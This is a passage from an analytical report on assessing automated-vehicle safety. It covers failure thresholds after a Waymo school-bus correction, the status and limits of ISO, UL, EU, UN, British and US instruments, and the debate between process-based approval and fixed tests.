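The last step, which the company should take before the release, is to write down what will count as a failure in the field, how it will count failures, and what it will do if there are too many. The 12 citations in about seven weeks are a baseline. Suppose Waymo had decided that four or more citations in the next seven school weeks would mean the correction had failed. If citations arrive independently of one another, the rule would work as follows.

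| True effect of the correction | Expected citations | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 99.8% |
| Halves the rate | 6 | 85% |
| Cuts the rate by 90% | 1.2 | 3% |

Applying the rule would almost always reveal a useless correction and would rarely lead to rejecting a good one. Citations are a poor measure, though, and a company with recordings from every car can do better by counting failures per encounter, which also keeps the limit fair as the fleet grows. Some events should count as failure even if they happen only once, such as a car passing a bus while a child is in the road.

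The count must include every car that passes a bus with active signals, because the danger to children at the bus stop is the same whatever the cause. If Waymo counted only cars that moved to make way for another vehicle, it would miss the Austin incident, and the correction could look perfect while cars continued to pass school buses. Engineers still need to know the causes to write the next correction.

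The limit should be set in advance, even if that seems rigid, because a company will probably have a good explanation for each event. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents. But in the autumn there were eight incidents by 6 November and three more on 9 November, and the nationwide halt came only after California had acted. A limit of two entries into closed lanes would probably have taken the cars off the freeways before three of them drove into a closure on Route 101 on 5 November.

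## What standards and laws require

Developers compile their safety files partly to show that they followed certain standards and partly to show that they obeyed the law. Standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires them. An assessor therefore needs to know the status of each standard and law, which is listed below as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Does it bind developers? |
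|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (faults) | Second edition, 2018 | No |
| ISO 21448 (functional insufficiencies) | First edition, 2022, due for revision | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | First edition, December 2024 | No |
| UL 4600 (the safety case) | Third edition, 2023 | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments since 24 March 2026 | Yes, for approval in the EU |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | Only where a country puts it into its own rules |
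| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by the UN forum on 24 June 2026; countries can object until 30 January 2027 | Not yet |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since 20 May 2024; the main approval scheme needs further regulations | In part |
| US federal rules | No standard measures how well an ADS drives | Vehicle standards and defect law do |

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

A developer who follows ISO 26262 should have a hazard analysis, safety goals, a description of the measures that stop a fault from violating those goals, and test results. None of this has to cover situations the designers left out, because the standard assumes the intended function is safe. Its rule about reviewers is still useful. At ASIL D, the most demanding level, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the department that developed the product, including its management and release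 authority, but may work for the same company.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers omissions in the specification. It divides the work into nine clauses, and each ends with documents an assessor can ask to see.

| Clause | What to look for in the file | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | What the function does, where it operates, its known limits and the countermeasures | How much detail to give |
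| 6. Hazards | Hazardous behaviours, their risk, and acceptance criteria for the residual risk | The criteria |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Weaknesses in planning, sensors and actuators, foreseeable misuse, and whether the response is acceptable | When the search has gone far enough |
| 8. Modifications | Design changes and restrictions, with the specification updated to match | Whether to improve the function or restrict it |
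| 9. Test strategy | A plan that links each test to a risk | The mix of simulation, track and road |
| 10. Known scenarios | Results for sensing, planning, actuation and the whole vehicle | How many variations to run |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | Validation results and an estimate of the remaining risk | How much driving is enough, and where |
| 12. Release | An evaluation of the whole case and a recommendation | Whether the evidence is sufficient |
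| 13. Operation | Topics to monitor and a process for resolving problems | What level of trouble calls for action |

A quick check is to follow one ordinary situation through the clauses. For example, if a pedestrian crosses midblock, the specification should describe how the vehicle responds, the analysis should list reasons that response might fail, and the tests should include such crossings. If the analysis under clause 7 omits the situation, good test results under clause 10 probably aren't evidence of how the vehicle handles it.

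Clause 11 is harder to judge because assessors have no list to compare the file with. They can still ask whether the validation driving used the release version on the intended roads, and whether the developer set its target before seeing the results.

The ISO standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the vehicle's user and other people on the road, so a developer can't leave out jaywalkers on the grounds that they are breaking the law. It covers advice from remote staff where that advice can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it would cover the wrong answer from Waymo's agent in Austin. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO now lists the standard as "to be revised", and clause numbers may change.

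### Training data and ISO/PAS 8800

A review of written requirements can miss an omission in the training data. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) rather than a full standard, addresses this by adapting the two older standards to components that use AI. The developer derives safety requirements for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then treats the dataset as a product that needs its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Finally, the developer writes an argument, supported by measurements, that the component is safe enough for its role.

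The specification doesn't set the number of examples or the tolerable error rate. For the Tempe crash, an assessor would look for a requirement that the data include people pushing bicycles at night, and a separate detection result for that group. A detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in a test set could miss the whole group if it makes up less than 1% of them.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

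A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes the safety case the main thing an assessor examines. The standard lists at length the topics the argument has to address, with examples and common mistakes. Developers can't omit the most important topics and need a recorded reason to omit many of the others. They also need an independent assessment and must take measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a driving test.

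The quality of the file therefore depends on the argument. Wagner and Carlan (2024), who work on safety cases for automated vehicles, distinguish a valid argument from a sound one. An argument is valid if its premises, taken as true, give enough confidence in the conclusion. It is sound if the premises are also true. Consider this invented example:

- **Claim:** the vehicle does not endanger people who cross the road.
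- **First premise:** it yields to everyone at a crosswalk.
- **Second premise:** people cross only at crosswalks.

The argument is valid but unsound, because the second premise is false. A developer could support the first premise with 10,000 successful simulations and never write down the second. The assessor has to find unwritten premises like this one, and the amount of evidence in the file does not show where they are.

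Wagner and Carlan add that a safety case can stop being valid or sound after release, because the world is complex and changes. For example, if a city removes a crosswalk near a school, a premise about where children cross may become false even though the software hasn't changed.

### The EU regulation

The EU uses type-approval, in which a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies type-approval to fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between hubs, and valet parking.

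Manufacturers have to consider nominal, failure and critical scenarios. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable and not critical. Failure scenarios involve broken components. Critical scenarios include glare, heavy rain, human factors, miscommunication, and edge cases such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". A developer who thinks midblock crossings are too rare to count as nominal therefore still has to deal with them as critical.

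An assessor can find the relevant evidence through the application form, which has entries for the ODD, the acceptance criteria, the choice of nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and the conditions in which the vehicle asks a remote operator for help. Under the regulation, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the ADS while the vehicle is stationary, but only if this is safe, and the ADS still does the driving. The developer therefore has to plan for a mistaken answer from the operator.

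According to DGITM (2022), a French-language summary of the rules, the ADS must handle pedestrians, cyclists, objects on the road, roadworks and police officers, among other things, in normal driving. In reasonably foreseeable critical situations within the ODD, it must avoid every collision that it can avoid safely.

Both "reasonably foreseeable" and the definition of unreasonable risk leave room for judgement. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A vehicle could therefore have an acceptable overall risk and still respond dangerously to school buses. An assessor should give the duties about particular situations at least as much weight as overall risk.

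The regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Under the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total at the end of June 2026. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis, simulation and shorter tests.

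The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, thinks a draft of the EU rules relied too much on documents. It argued in its comments that authorities should check compliance with another country's traffic rules on that country's roads as well as by audit. It also welcomed the requirement for anticipatory driving but objected that the draft included no explicit assessment of it. Anticipatory driving includes slowing down beside a queue of cars outside a school, and a car can pass an emergency-braking test without doing this.

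### The 2026 parking amendment

The latest EU amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds technical requirements for valet parking systems in preparation for approving them in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations of each type per year across the EU. At that rate, a company would need about three years to register a fleet the size of Waymo's as a single type.

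Parking vehicles may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. In some of the tests listed in the amendment, testers place a small dummy behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. In others, an object crosses in front of the moving vehicle, sometimes from behind an obstruction. The manufacturer selects the tests that fit its ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios.

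The test dummy represents the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the vehicle can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies what that is, and the definition sets no minimum size. If a manufacturer specified a child one metre tall, the vehicle could pass every test with that dummy and still fail to detect a crawling toddler. Hitting the toddler would break the rule against collisions, but the tests would not have revealed the danger.

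### The two UN texts

The UN forum adopted two texts with similar content because its members belong to two different agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also open to countries, such as the United States, that don't issue approvals. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems from SAE Level 3 upwards, which let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions.

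In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object, and otherwise enters into force on the date of its adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an estimate of about a month for the rules to take effect, which is wrong for this regulation. No developer can hold an approval under it in December 2026.

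The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies, quoted the draft GTR paragraph by paragraph in comments to NHTSA. The table uses that draft's numbering.

| Subject | Rule in the draft GTR of January 2026 | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The safety case must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations | How many scenarios are sufficient, and how to measure foreseeability |
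| Benchmark (3.1) | The ADS must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" | Who that driver is, and how to show equivalence |
| Driving (4.1.2) | The ADS must not cause collisions and must comply with traffic rules | What counts as causing a collision |
| Safety case (5.3) | A system description, a safety concept, an argument with evidence, and an independent review | Whether the reviewer may be an employee |
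| Assessment (6.3) | The authority reviews the safety case before deployment and may run its own tests | Whether to test at all, and in which scenarios |
| Reports from service (2.13 and Annex 4) | Prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on trends | Where the injury and damage thresholds apply |

The final versions may differ in detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describes the last changes to Regulation No. 185 as mostly renumbering and removing brackets, but the changes also amended the rules on fallback and data recording.

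The rule against causing collisions would offer little protection to someone crossing midblock, because a developer could argue that the pedestrian caused the crash. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing among the factors in the Tempe crash. The "competent and careful driver" benchmark is stronger, since such a driver brakes for a person in the road regardless of who has the right of way.

That benchmark still needs interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark. The proposal treats no single approach as better than the others. According to the summary, the examples include reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches.

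The choice of approach can change the result. In the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's vehicle did well compared with the company's model of an attentive driver, but an approach based on careful behaviour would also cover the vehicle's speed before the girl appeared. A developer that can choose its own approach will be tempted to pick the one its vehicle passes, so an assessor should ask for both.

Another paragraph requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. The Alliance objects that an agent may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A vehicle stranded in a live lane is dangerous, but in the Cruise crash the rule would have kept the vehicle from moving off with a pedestrian underneath.

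Reporting thresholds include medical attention and damage that requires a tow. An assessor should separately check how the developer will record and report events that involve neither, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

The official guidance on both texts was still unfinished in early December. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a refined version was expected for a September meeting. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance, the safety case and in-service reporting on the agenda of a session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

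### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. These definitions avoid the absolute wording of the UN draft, but they require somebody to decide what is acceptable.

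Ministers must set safety principles to guide decisions about authorising vehicles. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. The company behind a vehicle remains responsible for how it drives after authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame.

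The Act does not list scenarios or tests. Those details depend on the principles and on further regulations, and the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, so a developer there could not describe a pedestrian's ordinary midblock crossing as illegal.

### US federal rules

Under the US Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) in objective terms, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. If a vehicle on the road poses an unreasonable risk, the agency can treat this as a defect and order a recall.

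No Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) requires a manufacturer to show how an automated driving system (ADS) responds to unanticipated situations. Recent federal work mainly aims to remove obstacles to these systems. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed changes to a gear-selection standard written with human drivers in mind. NHTSA has also asked the public to identify requirements that hinder new technology and no longer serve a safety purpose. It still requires crash reporting, with reports of the most serious crashes due within five days.

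FMVSS No. 127 includes a fixed test that comes close to the Tempe scenario. The standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024 with a compliance date of September 2029, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, and its tests include pedestrians crossing in daylight and in darkness. An assessor would also have to check that this braking stays on while the ADS drives, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

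The GTR does not change these duties by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries that are party to the agreement are expected to begin a process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot explains why in writing. An American developer therefore does not need a safety case under federal law until NHTSA writes its own rule.

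### Would these instruments have exposed Uber's omission?

The table gives the likely result if a competent assessor applies each standard or law to a design like Uber's, which did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

| Instrument | Would it expose the omission? | How the omission could survive |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Probably not | The software does what its designers intended |
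| ISO 21448 | Probably, in the analysis or in road validation | The analysts assume that a human operator will brake |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | In part | Better data improves the labels, but the missing goal is in a hand-written rule |
| UL 4600 | Probably | The reviewer accepts the premise that people use crosswalks |
| EU regulation | Very probably, because pedestrians are among the listed road users | The tests use only pedestrians that the software labels correctly |
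| UN texts | Probably, through the benchmark | The authority reads the file but runs no tests |
| British Act | Probably, once the scheme is working | The principles are too general to make anyone look |
| US federal rules | Not before sale | NHTSA acts only after incidents reveal a defect |

None of these results would have helped Herzberg. In March 2018, only ISO 26262 and the US statute existed. Several of the newer instruments would not have covered Uber's car anyway, since ISO 21448 is for production vehicles and type-approval is for vehicles that manufacturers want to sell. An experimental car with an operator at the wheel comes mainly under road-testing rules, which in the United States are set by the states. The NTSB recommended compulsory safety assessments before testing to close this gap, but the recommendation has not been carried out.

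### Process-based approval and fixed tests

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the UN texts rely more on the safety management system (the roles and procedures a company uses to control risk), the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity", although authorities may also demand demonstrations or additional tests.

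The main argument for process is that a fixed list of tests is itself a specification and can't include situations nobody has thought of. Such lists also change slowly. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN group on emergency braking agreed in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. The new rules should enter into force in September 2028, more than ten years after a car killed a pedestrian at night in Tempe, and the transition will last until 2030 or 2031.

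Carmakers object that process requirements give them no clear target. In its comments, the Alliance supported adopting the GTR but argued that the human benchmark lacks objective criteria, and that open-ended duties about foreseeable situations "effectively create an infinite test space". It added that rules about a company's procedures set no minimum level of safety, because the results depend on who carries out the procedures. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe the same tension across automated-vehicle law. Companies need enough legal certainty to know what to build, which concrete metrics and checklists can provide, but lawmakers also want to avoid overregulation.

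Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, largely agrees with the industry about the benchmark. It told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria that both manufacturers and the agency can apply. This criticism is probably right, given that two groups with such different interests make it.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about who should check the evidence. The Alliance opposes review before deployment, arguing that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff for it and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. It wants NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on vehicles already in service. It would also let independent reviewers come from within the company, as ISO 26262 does. Consumer Reports wants the agency or outside experts to evaluate the claims. Otherwise,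 it warns, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough.

Consumer Reports has the better argument on this point. People who share an unwritten premise are the least likely to notice it, and colleagues in another department may well share it. The industry's concern about capacity is still serious, because an authority without enough experts could approve a bad file and give the public false confidence. That is a reason to build up the authority's expertise and start by reviewing a few critical claims, rather than leave the whole review to manufacturers.

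The Alliance recommends replacing the benchmark with the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure than careful driving. Consumer Reports points out that US regulators mostly decide which risks are unreasonable through their powers over defects and noncompliance, so under the present system they would usually decide after the vehicles were on the road.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports also disagree about software updates. The Alliance fears that extensive documentation will freeze specifications and slow improvements, while Consumer Reports argues that a company needs structured processes to keep its safety claims true as the software changes. Waymo's school-bus failures support Consumer Reports' view, because a duty to update the safety case would have given the company a reason to look for rules that relied on the old prediction method. A change that affects no such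 rule could have much shorter documentation.

Another objection, raised by the Alliance, is that a candid safety case could be used in lawsuits against the company that wrote it, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Engineers who expect this may describe weaknesses vaguely, which would make the safety case less useful for finding gaps. Congress could limit the use of such documents in court, as it did with NTSB reports, but this would make it harder for victims to prove what a company knew.

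In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. A fixed test is compatible with that preference because it can specify the result, such as stopping before a person in the road, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

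Such a test is good at exposing a missing response. A car with Uber's software would probably have failed the first time testers pushed a bicycle across its path at night, regardless of what its documents contained. The test is much worse at exposing an occasional failure, because a car that hits the dummy in one run out of five still has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row. Developers can also tune a car to a published test, and a car that stops for a standard dummy may not stop for a person in a wheelchair.

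The EU's parking rules combine fixed tests with a safety case. They list basic tests, allow the authority to add scenarios from the system's operational design domain, and require the manufacturer to justify the whole system. The same arrangement would suit road vehicles. Every car would be tested on a short list of ordinary dangers, including a person crossing midblock in daylight and in darkness. The authority would then choose further variants that the developer has not seen, and the safety case would cover situations that no practical set of tests can.

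The draft GTR allowed confirmatory tests but left them "at the option of the Contracting Party". One country could therefore test whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian before accepting its safety case, while another could accept the same case after reviewing only the documents.
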